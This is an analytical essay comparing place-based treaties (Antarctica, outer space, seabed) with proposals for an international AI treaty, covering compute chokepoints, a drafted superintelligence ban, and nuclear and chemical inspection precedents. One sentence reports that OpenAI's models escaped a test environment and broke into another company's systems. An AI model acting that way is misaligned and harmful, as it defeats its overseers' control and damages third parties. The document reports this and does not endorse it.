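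Defenders can cite the space treaty's rule that every state must authorise and supervise its own companies. *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, proposes a similar rule for hacking. A state's responsibility for an attack from its territory would depend on whether it had authorised or supervised the attackers or made real efforts to stop them. The essay acknowledges that blame is hard to establish even in space, for instance after an American and a Russian satellite collided in 2009. Figueroa's complaint is serious, but it applies to a treaty on any model, so it gives no reason to prefer, say, a nuclear precedent to the seabed, where the rules were written with mining companies in mind.

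### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Few critics discuss Antarctica, space or the seabed. Most argue against governing AI like nuclear weapons, an analogy whose limits Chesterman calls "obvious". They often argue, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* does, that AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that governments could keep from others.

Muhammad Amir, an international relations researcher at Deakin University, makes this argument clearly in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026). He responds to a careful proposal for pausing AI, in which the few actors who can build the most capable systems would slow down together once they reached agreed risk thresholds, and would check one another's compliance. He accepts arms control as the right model for the content of the agreement,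 including red lines, declared thresholds, verification where possible and crisis channels, but he thinks such an agreement would lack a means of enforcement. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI needs data, algorithms, compute and talent, which are spread across the world economy. He writes that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," so each government would have to hold back while suspecting that its rival had not.

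One of Amir's examples supports him less than he thinks. He reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company could comply only by disabling them for every user, and it pointed out that the vulnerability behind the order could be reproduced in rival systems. Amir takes this as proof that no regulator controls the race. But the department had considerable leverage, since a single order to one firm removed some of the world's leading models from use everywhere. The order did nothing about the rival systems, and governments usually deal with that kind of problem through a treaty.

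Amir argues that governments should concentrate on limits that each side benefits from keeping, whatever the other does. He proposes a binding rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, and direct crisis lines between major powers for use when an automated system raises an alarm. The crisis lines fit his description well, since neither side gains from a war that starts by mistake. The rule on lethal force fits less well, because a commander whose drones lose radio contact would gain by letting them choose their own targets, and would gain most if the enemy was still waiting for a human to approve each shot.

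These criticisms matter for place-based treaties because the nuclear comparison is in some ways easier to defend. Nuclear inspectors already visit industrial plants on the territory of states, so nuclear agreements have had to deal with both industry and sovereign territory, which the treaties for Antarctica and the Moon did not. If AI is too dispersed and too hard to inspect even for the nuclear model, a treaty about an empty continent has still less to offer on enforcement. AI developers don't need uranium, whose scarcity helps nuclear inspectors, or the ships and supplies that Antarctica's remoteness required and that other countries would notice.

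Another objection to the nuclear comparison doesn't apply to these treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics contrast today's disagreement about AI's risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. No disaster in Antarctica or in orbit preceded the treaties of 1959 and 1967, so those who take them as a model need not wait for one. Röhrlich also doubts the contrast. Several founders of the nuclear order thought they could not stop the weapons from spreading, and more than a decade passed between the end of the war and the creation of the IAEA.

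The one direct criticism of the Antarctic Treaty comes from *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, and it is not about place. The essay compares many proposed AI treaties to the Antarctic one because they do not address the main danger. It argues that the 1959 treaty only kept nuclear tests and nuclear waste off one continent while the arms race continued everywhere else. It calls for a treaty prohibiting artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until developers can show that it is safe.

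This undersells the Antarctic Treaty, which also bans military bases and every other kind of weapons test. The history in Musto nevertheless supports the main point. The Eisenhower administration feared that the Soviet Union might put nuclear weapons in Antarctica, but it also liked that rules for such an isolated continent seemed unlikely to affect disarmament talks elsewhere. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, later told Congress that the treaty was a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space, and he was soon proved right about space. A marginal agreement can therefore lead to others, but the space treaty came just over seven years after the Antarctic Treaty, and the bans on bases still applied only where nobody had any.

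The LessWrong essay agrees with Harding that governments should start talks before they have settled the details, but it gives the opposite reason for expecting success. Harding admires the space treaty for its modesty, whereas the essay argues that strong treaties come from a clear goal that most governments share. Its example of failure is the pandemic treaty proposed in 2021. Countries never agreed on its purpose, and in the essay's view they ended up with almost no real commitments.

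### Redrafting the Antarctic Treaty for AI

A direct test of the comparison is to replace "Antarctica" with "AI" in the main articles of *The Antarctic Treaty* and see what still makes sense.

Article VI of the Antarctic Treaty sets the area the treaty covers. An AI treaty that "applies to general-purpose AI" would name a subject but no area. One that applied to "the territory of the parties" would cover most of the inhabited world if enough states joined. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does something like this, requiring each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". The clause is legally sound, but it would restrict the parties far more than Article VI did, because a state that gave up an AI activity on all its territory could not carry on with it somewhere else. Antarctica was the only place where the Soviet Union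 and the United States had promised not to explode nuclear devices. The Antarctic Treaty came into force in June 1961, and by the end of September both were exploding them again elsewhere.

The closest equivalent to a bounded area in AI may be a single use that states can renounce while keeping all the others. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which covered a single continent, this agreement had a narrow scope and was acceptable because it required the governments involved to give up little. It did not limit how capable AI models could become.

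The main ban in Article I could be adapted to read "States shall use general-purpose AI for peaceful purposes only", which is clear enough for a government to sign. Armed forces would then have to stop using AI for intelligence, logistics and target selection, all of which Amir describes as already under way. The examples in Article I are harder to adapt. A weapons test in Antarctica had no innocent explanation, but a laboratory may test its model's ability to break into computer networks in order to find out whether the model is safe to release. A ban on testing dangerous abilities would therefore stop some of the work that makes AI safer. The permission for military staff and equipment to take part in research needs no change.

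Article V, which forbids nuclear explosions, is a better model because it bans a definite event. "No party shall permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP" has the same form. But seismographs can detect a large explosion from another continent, and no instrument does the same for a training run. Negotiators have also narrowed the Antarctic ban before when applying it elsewhere. According to Musto, the Soviet Union wanted to demilitarise the ocean floor completely, while the United States argued that a ban on nuclear weapons alone would be easier to enforce and would still address the greatest threat. A 1971 treaty, separate from the mining rules in Part XI, adopted the narrower ban.

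The freeze on territorial claims in Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty would have no purpose in an AI treaty. No state claims sovereignty over AI, and the firms that own models own them under ordinary national law, so there is no dispute to suspend. A drafter might try to freeze capacity instead: "No party shall enlarge its existing computing capacity while this treaty is in force." But Article IV let Chile and the United Kingdom go on running stations on the same peninsula while they disagreed about who owned it, whereas a freeze on capacity would stop the activity itself. It would also preserve the leader's advantage, which the countries behind would be unlikely to accept.

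The legal technique of Article IV is still useful because it allows a state to sign without conceding its position in a dispute. China could join an AI treaty without recognising American export controls on chips as lawful, and the United States could join without promising to lift them. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could use the same kind of clause.

The inspection rule in Article VII could be applied to AI almost word for word: "Observers shall have complete freedom of access at any time to all data centres." Data centres are at least as easy to find as research stations, but a host would give up much more by opening them. A station in Antarctica holds few secrets, and most parties do not accept that the land under it belongs to anyone. A data centre holds model weights worth a great deal to a rival, and the observers would be nationals of that rival. Leicht, in *The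 Early Death of International AI Governance*, considers third-party access to weights and training processes too politically damaging for both the United States and China at present. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which supplies the full text of a possible treaty and argues for adopting it, lists the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks.

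Article VIII also makes observers subject only to the courts of their own country. This avoided an argument about whose courts had authority in Antarctica. The same rule for AI inspectors in Virginia or Shanghai would take authority away from a state that undoubtedly has it, although governments have granted similar immunity to arms inspectors.

AI's lack of a location doesn't explain all of this. The Antarctic right to inspect at any time was not extended even to the Moon. Musto records that the United States asked for the same unrestricted access there, but the Soviet Union successfully insisted on reciprocity and prior arrangement, for reasons of safety. The Moon belonged to nobody and had no secret installations, so the obstacle was at least partly what the Soviet government was willing to accept.

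Some of the treaty's less famous clauses would suit AI rather well. Article VII also obliges states to announce expeditions and stations in advance, and an AI treaty could require them to announce large training runs and new data centres. Article X commits each party to appropriate efforts to see that "no one" acts against the treaty's principles, which would cover firms. Article IX gives a vote to the original signatories and to later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. A similar test based on AI research would be hard to defend. Antarctica has no permanent inhabitants who could object to being excluded, but people in countries with little AI research could. Chesterman cites a United Nations report finding that seven rich countries were party to all of the most prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries were party to none. Giving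 votes only to countries with large AI programmes would make that imbalance permanent.

The Antarctic Treaty's review clause would fail for AI because the technology changes too fast. Under Article XII, a party could call a conference to review how the treaty was working only after it had been in force for thirty years, and thirty years ago the best-known achievement in AI was a chess program.

### Which differences matter

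Five functions cover most of what the three treaties do, and each of them relied on something different about the places.

| Function | What it relied on | Does AI have this? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring purposes | Nothing about the place, only a subject that governments could name | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Banning an activity | A clear edge; little or nothing under way inside it; freedom to carry on elsewhere | Only for a few things that nobody does yet | A threshold, or a ban on one specific use |
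| Freezing claims | Rival claims to land, with no owner whom everyone recognised | No | A clause that lets states sign without conceding a dispute |
| Inspecting | Facilities that stand out; hosts with few secrets and no undisputed right to refuse entry | The buildings stand out, but the hosts have secrets and can refuse | Inspection that reveals less, with the host's consent |
| Licensing | No earlier owner or regulator; exclusive rights to a plot, which miners want | No | National licences, or control over something developers need |

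On this reading, the lack of a boundary is one of the weaker objections, though it is the one in the slogan "AI is not a place". It rules out a clause defining the area a treaty covers, but a threshold or a list of forbidden uses can do a similar job, though either needs more upkeep. The role of firms is not decisive either, since the space and seabed regimes both make room for companies. Copying is a much more serious problem because inspectors cannot count copies, which undermines any ban on possessing a model, and none of the five functions offers a remedy. The extent of AI's present use is just as serious, because the successful bans in Antarctica and on the Moon required the parties to give up so little.

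Chesterman recalls a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control is difficult and expensive. Antarctica and the Moon stayed in the early stage for a long time because they are cold, remote and of little commercial use. A treaty drafter who wanted the same conditions for AI would have to look for abilities that no developer has yet achieved.

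The comparison may also mislead by suggesting too few options. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025) warns that analogies with older technologies can "constrain our imaginations", because the people who govern advanced AI will have advanced AI to help them. An observer in 1961 had a notebook and a camera, whereas a future inspector might use an AI system that examines a developer's records, reports only whether it found a violation, and deletes everything else. A reader of the Antarctic Treaty would be unlikely to think of this option, though it is speculative and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system.

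Licensing depends on place. Member states control deep-sea mining through the International Seabed Authority, and mining companies want its contracts because each one gives exclusive rights to the minerals in one stretch of seabed. Without those rights, a company could spend years surveying a deposit only for a competitor to mine it, and few banks would lend on such terms. An AI developer would get nothing comparable from an international licence. One firm's training run takes nothing from another firm that a licence could protect, and the large developers already have their data centres and customers. An AI licensing body would therefore have to rely on compulsion, either from governments willing to close unlicensed data centres or from suppliers who refused to sell chips to firms without a licence.

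## The reply that chips and data centres supply the missing chokepoints

Refusing to sell chips to unlicensed firms could work because very few companies can make the chips. Some writers' whole answer to the critics depends on this. They concede that software has no location and that anyone with a copy can run it, and they propose regulating the machines instead.

The argument is that developers need enormous amounts of compute to train the most capable models, and that this compute comes from machines, each with a manufacturer, an owner and a location. A government that controls who gets the machines and what the owners do with them therefore has some control over which models get built, even though the models are only files.

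The first step describes how AI has developed since about 2010, and that could change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, doubling about every five and a half months. If somebody found a way to build equally capable models on ordinary computers, the rest of the argument would fail.

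### Four properties of compute

In 2018, Tim Hwang drew attention to hardware as a way to influence AI. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues, nineteen people from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, were the first to set out the argument in full. They say that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute is detectable because a large training run takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Unlike copied weights, it is also excludable, because a manufacturer can refuse to sell chips and a cloud company can cut off a customer's access to the computers in its data centres.

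Numerical limits are possible because chips are quantifiable. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the maximum computation their owner can have used for training. The H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA that treaty drafters use as a unit of measurement, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A hundred thousand of them could complete the trillion-weight training run in the earlier example, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in about a week. Sixteen would need 120 years. An inspector who knows only how many chips a company has can therefore rule out many training runs, but cannot tell what the chips are computing.

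A handful of firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, and newcomers cannot quickly add capacity when those firms refuse to sell. Governments can measure compute, and this inelasticity also makes it a chokepoint.

Sastry and colleagues list three ways governments could use these properties. Governments could see more of what developers are doing, for instance through an international register of chips. They could steer compute towards beneficial projects or a joint international project. They could also enforce rules, for instance by limiting how many chips an owner can connect, or by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run starts. The nineteen co-authors differed widely over which of these measures, if any, would be desirable. A government could accept all their claims about hardware and still want only a register.

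### From the lithography machine to the data centre

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on discs of silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that use it. ASML supplies these machines to chip factories but never handles the chips themselves. A factory without its machines has great difficulty producing the most advanced chips.

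NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, but other companies manufacture them. A chip design is a file that a thief could copy as easily as a set of model weights, but it is of little use without a manufacturer willing and able to make the chip.

The factory usually belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that only two or three plants run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to avoid delays. Two or three companies dominate that market. Other firms package the processor and memory together, test the result and build it into servers. China has its own supply chain, which produces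 some notable AI chips and could weaken the chokepoint.

The chips end up in data centres owned by AI developers or cloud companies. These owners far outnumber the chip manufacturers. Cloud companies know who their customers are, or could find out, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would require them to check their customers' identities, as banks do.

A government that withholds lithography machines, at the start of the supply chain, limits how many chips the world will have in five years but does not affect those already sold. It can control existing chips by supervising data centres, at the other end of the chain, but it has to find the chips first. A treaty that relied on only one of these controls would leave a large gap, and the most detailed draft treaty so far covers both.

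### A complete draft treaty

*An International Agreement*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, drafts a treaty whose parties would undertake not to create artificial superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their real purpose. The ban therefore depends almost entirely on the limits on compute.

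| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training below these limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with the prior approval of inspectors |
| Training on a small scale | Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips together or linked by a fast network | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at a declared and monitored site |

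Developers had already exceeded the top limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about three times as much compute. Older models have a separate limit because people can already copy them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. The drafters see no way to stop people from using those models, but they think it feasible to prevent large modifications.

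The sixteen-chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster can do harmless work but would take a long time to break the ban. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which few hobbyists spend. The drafters would consider a limit of eight, but lowering the limit makes violators harder to find.

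Each party would have to bring all larger clusters into declared sites within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. By the same deadline, it would have to submit a register of its chips, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

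Existing chips would stay in use and in private hands. A large data centre could stay in place and keep running existing models under supervision, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If they could not confirm that a site was following the rules, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Whether these methods can distinguish permitted from forbidden work is a separate and difficult question.

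Supervision of new chips would start in the factory. Parties could normally sell chips to one another but not to non-parties. The rules on chip-making equipment would be stricter, because a factory remains useful for much longer than the few years a chip does, and a country might otherwise join, build up its industry and then leave. The Executive Council would have to approve transfers of equipment and could also cap the number of chips made each year.

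The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. A technical body under a director-general keeps the registers and proposes changes to the limits, and either member can veto its decisions. Before any medium-sized training run, the developer must hand over the code and give American and Chinese inspectors at the site supervised access to the data, and inspectors from both countries must then approve the run in writing. This is closer to the Antarctic system than to the seabed one, because rivals inspect each other directly. It gives inspectors much more power, however, since an observer in Antarctica can report a violation but cannot forbid an expedition.

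The draft's weakest provision is probably the one for suspected secret sites. A party may ask for a challenge inspection, up to twenty a year in any one country, and the host must then open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only members are the United States and China, the two countries that most need to watch each other. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. If an inspection were blocked under the AI draft, each side would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the other side promises not to obstruct, and on whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum.

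### Why a treaty about chips also restricts research

The drafters did not think hardware limits would be enough. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year to a third of its previous level. At that rate, if sixteen H100s needed two years to train a model, the same chips could train an equally capable one in nine days four years later. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, allow developers to spread training over many small sites, or improve the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

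A national agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is manageable because the leading companies together employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They also count about 70,000 attendees at the main AI conferences, and concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

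The most complete treaty built on regulating compute also forbids scientists to publish or teach certain things. This is a serious concession, because regulating compute was attractive as a way to leave knowledge alone, since knowledge is hard to confine and most democracies are reluctant to try. A chokepoint in hardware may hold for some years without such a ban, but on the drafters' own figures it would not hold for the decades they have in mind.

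The draft also leaves much of the use of AI unregulated. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a trillion weights stored at one byte each, so a group with stolen or openly released weights could run a very large model without declaring anything. The drafters accepted this because they did not consider the models of August 2025 dangerous enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that supervising inference would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if governments let AI advance for longer before acting, and developers have since released much stronger models.

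### A pause button in the hardware

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" for halting dangerous training runs. They took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they too want a register of chips, export controls and limits on production.

They rely more on the chips themselves. A chip might stop working after a set number of operations, need its licence renewed periodically, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Enforcement would then depend less on foreign inspectors visiting data centres. The institute also wants such devices, but its draft starts with on-site inspectors because it expects reliable devices to take another two to five years to develop. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware modifications are not ready.

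The two proposals also deal differently with improving algorithms. The pause button would have experts lower the compute limit whenever a new model matched older ones using less compute. It does not list a research ban among its mechanisms, which makes it much easier for a democracy to accept. But the limit would fall each year towards the computing power of an office or a home, and the experts would always be reacting to a model that somebody had already trained.

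### How far hardware resembles a place

Chips and data centres offer a treaty some of the same advantages as Antarctica and outer space. Inspectors can visit a chip because it is in one building, even if copies of the model it runs are in a hundred. Chips also come from few suppliers. In January 1967, reaching orbit required a rocket from one of three countries, and today the chips in leading data centres are usually made by TSMC with ASML machines. Chips can also be counted, unlike copies of a file, so an observer can check those in a data centre against the register, as an observer in Antarctica can check a station against its notification.

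Unlike Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed when their treaties were made, chips are on the territory of states that can refuse entry, and they are already in heavy use.

The entry points to AI also differ from the old ones because one side of the rivalry controls them. No country controlled the sea route to Antarctica, and both superpowers had rockets. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, counts it as an advantage that "Western countries and like-minded democracies" control the supply chain. That control would help with enforcement, but it also gives China a reason not to sign. The draft agreement would restrict research into better ways of making chips, which could keep China from ever catching up if read strictly. A common limit on training would also cancel the United States' lead in models, which the drafters list among the drawbacks. Negotiators would have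 to decide whether the two losses balance, but a treaty that preserved only the American advantage would have little chance of being agreed.

Taiwan is a further complication because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The drafters cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A clause like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty would help, because China could accept inspections in Taiwan more easily if the text stated that they had no bearing on its claim.

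### Who holds this view in 2026

Miotti (2026) makes the case most directly in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He calls for an international ban and argues that governments could enforce it because advanced AI depends on a large industrial process. He names the same three companies, TSMC, ASML and NVIDIA, and adds that data centres of the size now required are visible in satellite images. Member countries would stop developing superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it. He expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make monitoring impossible eventually, possibly within a few years. He repeated the call for a ban in *TIME* in September.

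His organisation, ControlAI, sees data centres as a means of checking on a ban on dangerous AI, and does not want to get rid of the hardware. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, rejects a ban on new American data centres because it would not address the risk directly and dangerous AI could still be built.

Support for a prohibition is broader than support for this way of enforcing it. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne bases his argument on the danger and every state's interest in avoiding it, and does not discuss chips. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime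 minister to back the British bill, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

Employees of leading AI developers have asked for something weaker. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to slow the automation of AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

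The signatories' reasoning fits a treaty well. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* summarises it, all of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company or country that slows down alone loses to its rivals. Each therefore needs proof that the others have slowed down too. Counting chips is one way to get it, but the statement, signed by nearly 1,400 employees, does not commit them to that method. Amodei has since suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry has not even agreed on what to measure, which could be the models' abilities, the total compute, or the share of compute that goes into developing new models.

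### The objection that nobody would sign

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, thinks such proposals rest on a mistaken assumption that international control of AI is a design problem and that a clever enough treaty would suit everyone. In a March 2025 essay on the "early death" of international AI governance, he argues that no such treaty exists because the countries that matter do not want one.

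The United States can regulate its own developers without help, and it wants little from other countries on AI. A Chinese initiative would make Washington suspicious of everyone who joined it. Middle-sized powers lack leverage, and the leading countries would see any proposal from them as an attempt to catch up. Leicht grants that verification has improved technically, but not that this makes it acceptable to governments that guard their models more closely every year.

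He also thinks treaties are too slow. Governments keep changing their view of what AI is, and each time they reopen what they had settled. The European Union's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation. When the subject became important to heads of government, they distrusted the compromises their officials had made, and the law nearly failed. A treaty negotiated over years would go through this several times.

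Leicht expects only narrow agreements, and only after something has gone wrong. His models are the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which became possible once Britain could no longer afford the arms race, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one country and one danger. He advises researchers to have short, separable proposals ready for a crisis meeting. Chatham House, the London institute, likewise considers cooperation close to impossible for now and thinks that lasting rules may emerge only from a crisis.

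The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that the political will does not exist. It argues that the will would appear if leaders understood the danger, that governments could begin with easy steps such as sharing information, and that a finished text should be ready when leaders want one. It cites the same naval treaty for a different lesson. That treaty made the great powers scrap ships they already had, so there is precedent for setting a limit below current practice.

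Miotti replies that people were just as pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because fear of retaliation explains much of that record, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the weapons anyway. The drafters themselves think that if a single country outside an AI agreement built superintelligence, it would be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so matching the success rate of non-proliferation would not be good enough.

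Others try to show that the incentives could change. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will not agree to stay in second place for ever, and wants the United States to threaten throttling to bring China to a mutual deal. If the threat concerns chips, the chokepoint would help to secure a treaty as well as enforce it. But each use of the chokepoint gives China another reason to build its own factories. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it contained shared warning signs and brakes that both sides could enforce. This is a fair answer to the point about rivalry, but not to Leicht's point about what a country gives up by letting a rival look inside.

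The politics have shifted since Leicht's essay, but not all in one direction. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. In the same month, Trump showed no interest in a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for one as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, in his exchange with Leicht, attributes the Chinese reaction to geopolitics and thinks it could change if Chinese companies saw similar dangers in their own models. In November, Matt Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts, much as in the United States, but not outright rejection.

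Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still regards a complete pause as a blunder, but now expects governments to try to slow AI down at some point soon. He thinks that Congress or the president might act without waiting for China, and that politicians without a better method would simply shut down a laboratory or two. Limits on compute are appealing because they are easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks companies could get round them fairly easily. For example, a developer ordered to shift compute from training to inference could have its existing model write millions of worked solutions, count this as inference, and train the next model on the results.

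Leicht and the drafters still disagree mainly about the order of events. If an alarming but survivable accident comes while a few factories still make nearly all the chips, governments can adopt a short agreement prepared in advance, and it may work. If the accident comes after cheaper training methods have spread, governments will have the political will to act but will no longer be able to enforce limits by counting chips. A register of large chip clusters would be the easiest part of the draft to adopt early. It forbids no training or research, and any later limit on compute would need it.

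## The case for other precedents

Most treaties apply to a material, a weapon or an activity wherever it occurs, and few apply to a place. Nuclear inspectors check plutonium in any building that holds it, and an airline that flies abroad must meet the same basic safety standards in every country it serves. Someone can therefore reject the treaties for Antarctica and the Moon as models and still want an AI treaty, and most people who have proposed one use other models.

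*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI, sorts these proposals into seven models by what a new body would do: build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate regulation, enforce limits, respond to emergencies, run joint research or share out benefits. It lists 35 familiar examples of such bodies, 24 neglected ones and 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Antarctica, space and the sea rarely appear. Maas and Villalobos suggest the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee as a neglected example of scientific advice, and cite Harding on the space treaty and Nemitz on the court and other institutions of the law of the sea. Most proposals for inspection and enforcement draw on nuclear agreements.

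The survey may understate interest in the place-based treaties, because it covers institutions, and the Antarctic and space treaties began without any. But the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which a Chinese and a British institute led jointly, draws on similar models from nuclear safety, climate science, trade and public health.

### Counting a scarce material

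A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country can make either only in specialised plants. The IAEA's checks, known as nuclear safeguards, are therefore largely bookkeeping. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they find, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it between visits. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb possible, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters.

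Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology. If the agency's 35-member board finds that a state has broken the rules, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone itself.

An AI version of the IAEA would need an input that is scarce, measurable and dangerous above a known quantity. Chips are scarce for now, and inspectors can count them. But AI has no equivalent of the eight kilograms of plutonium, because the amount needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, whereas the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that even Sastry and colleagues, who favour regulating chips, concede that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive,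 and that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without its means of knowing what states are doing.

Defenders answer that the IAEA also began small. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 states now belong to it. Critics argue from the same history that an AI agency that took forty years to develop would come far too late. Maas and Villalobos cite scholars who point out that the IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and gained much of its present power to verify only through a 1997 protocol.

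The bargain that exchanged nuclear technology for inspection would also be hard to repeat. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argue in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that countries accepted strict conditions because they had no other supplier, since both superpowers wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If Washington attached strict conditions to AI today, a country could turn to China, or download an open-weight model without promising anything in return.

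### Declaring and inspecting factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A ban on every poisonous chemical would have closed much of the chemical industry. Chlorine, for example, killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915, but it also disinfects drinking water. The convention covers any toxic chemical unless the owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use.

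The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules, which run from nerve agents with almost no civilian use to chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Every member state must have a national authority, and companies that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical declare it to that authority. The authority passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit the sites. A state that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection at twelve hours' notice, which the host may not refuse, but no state asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

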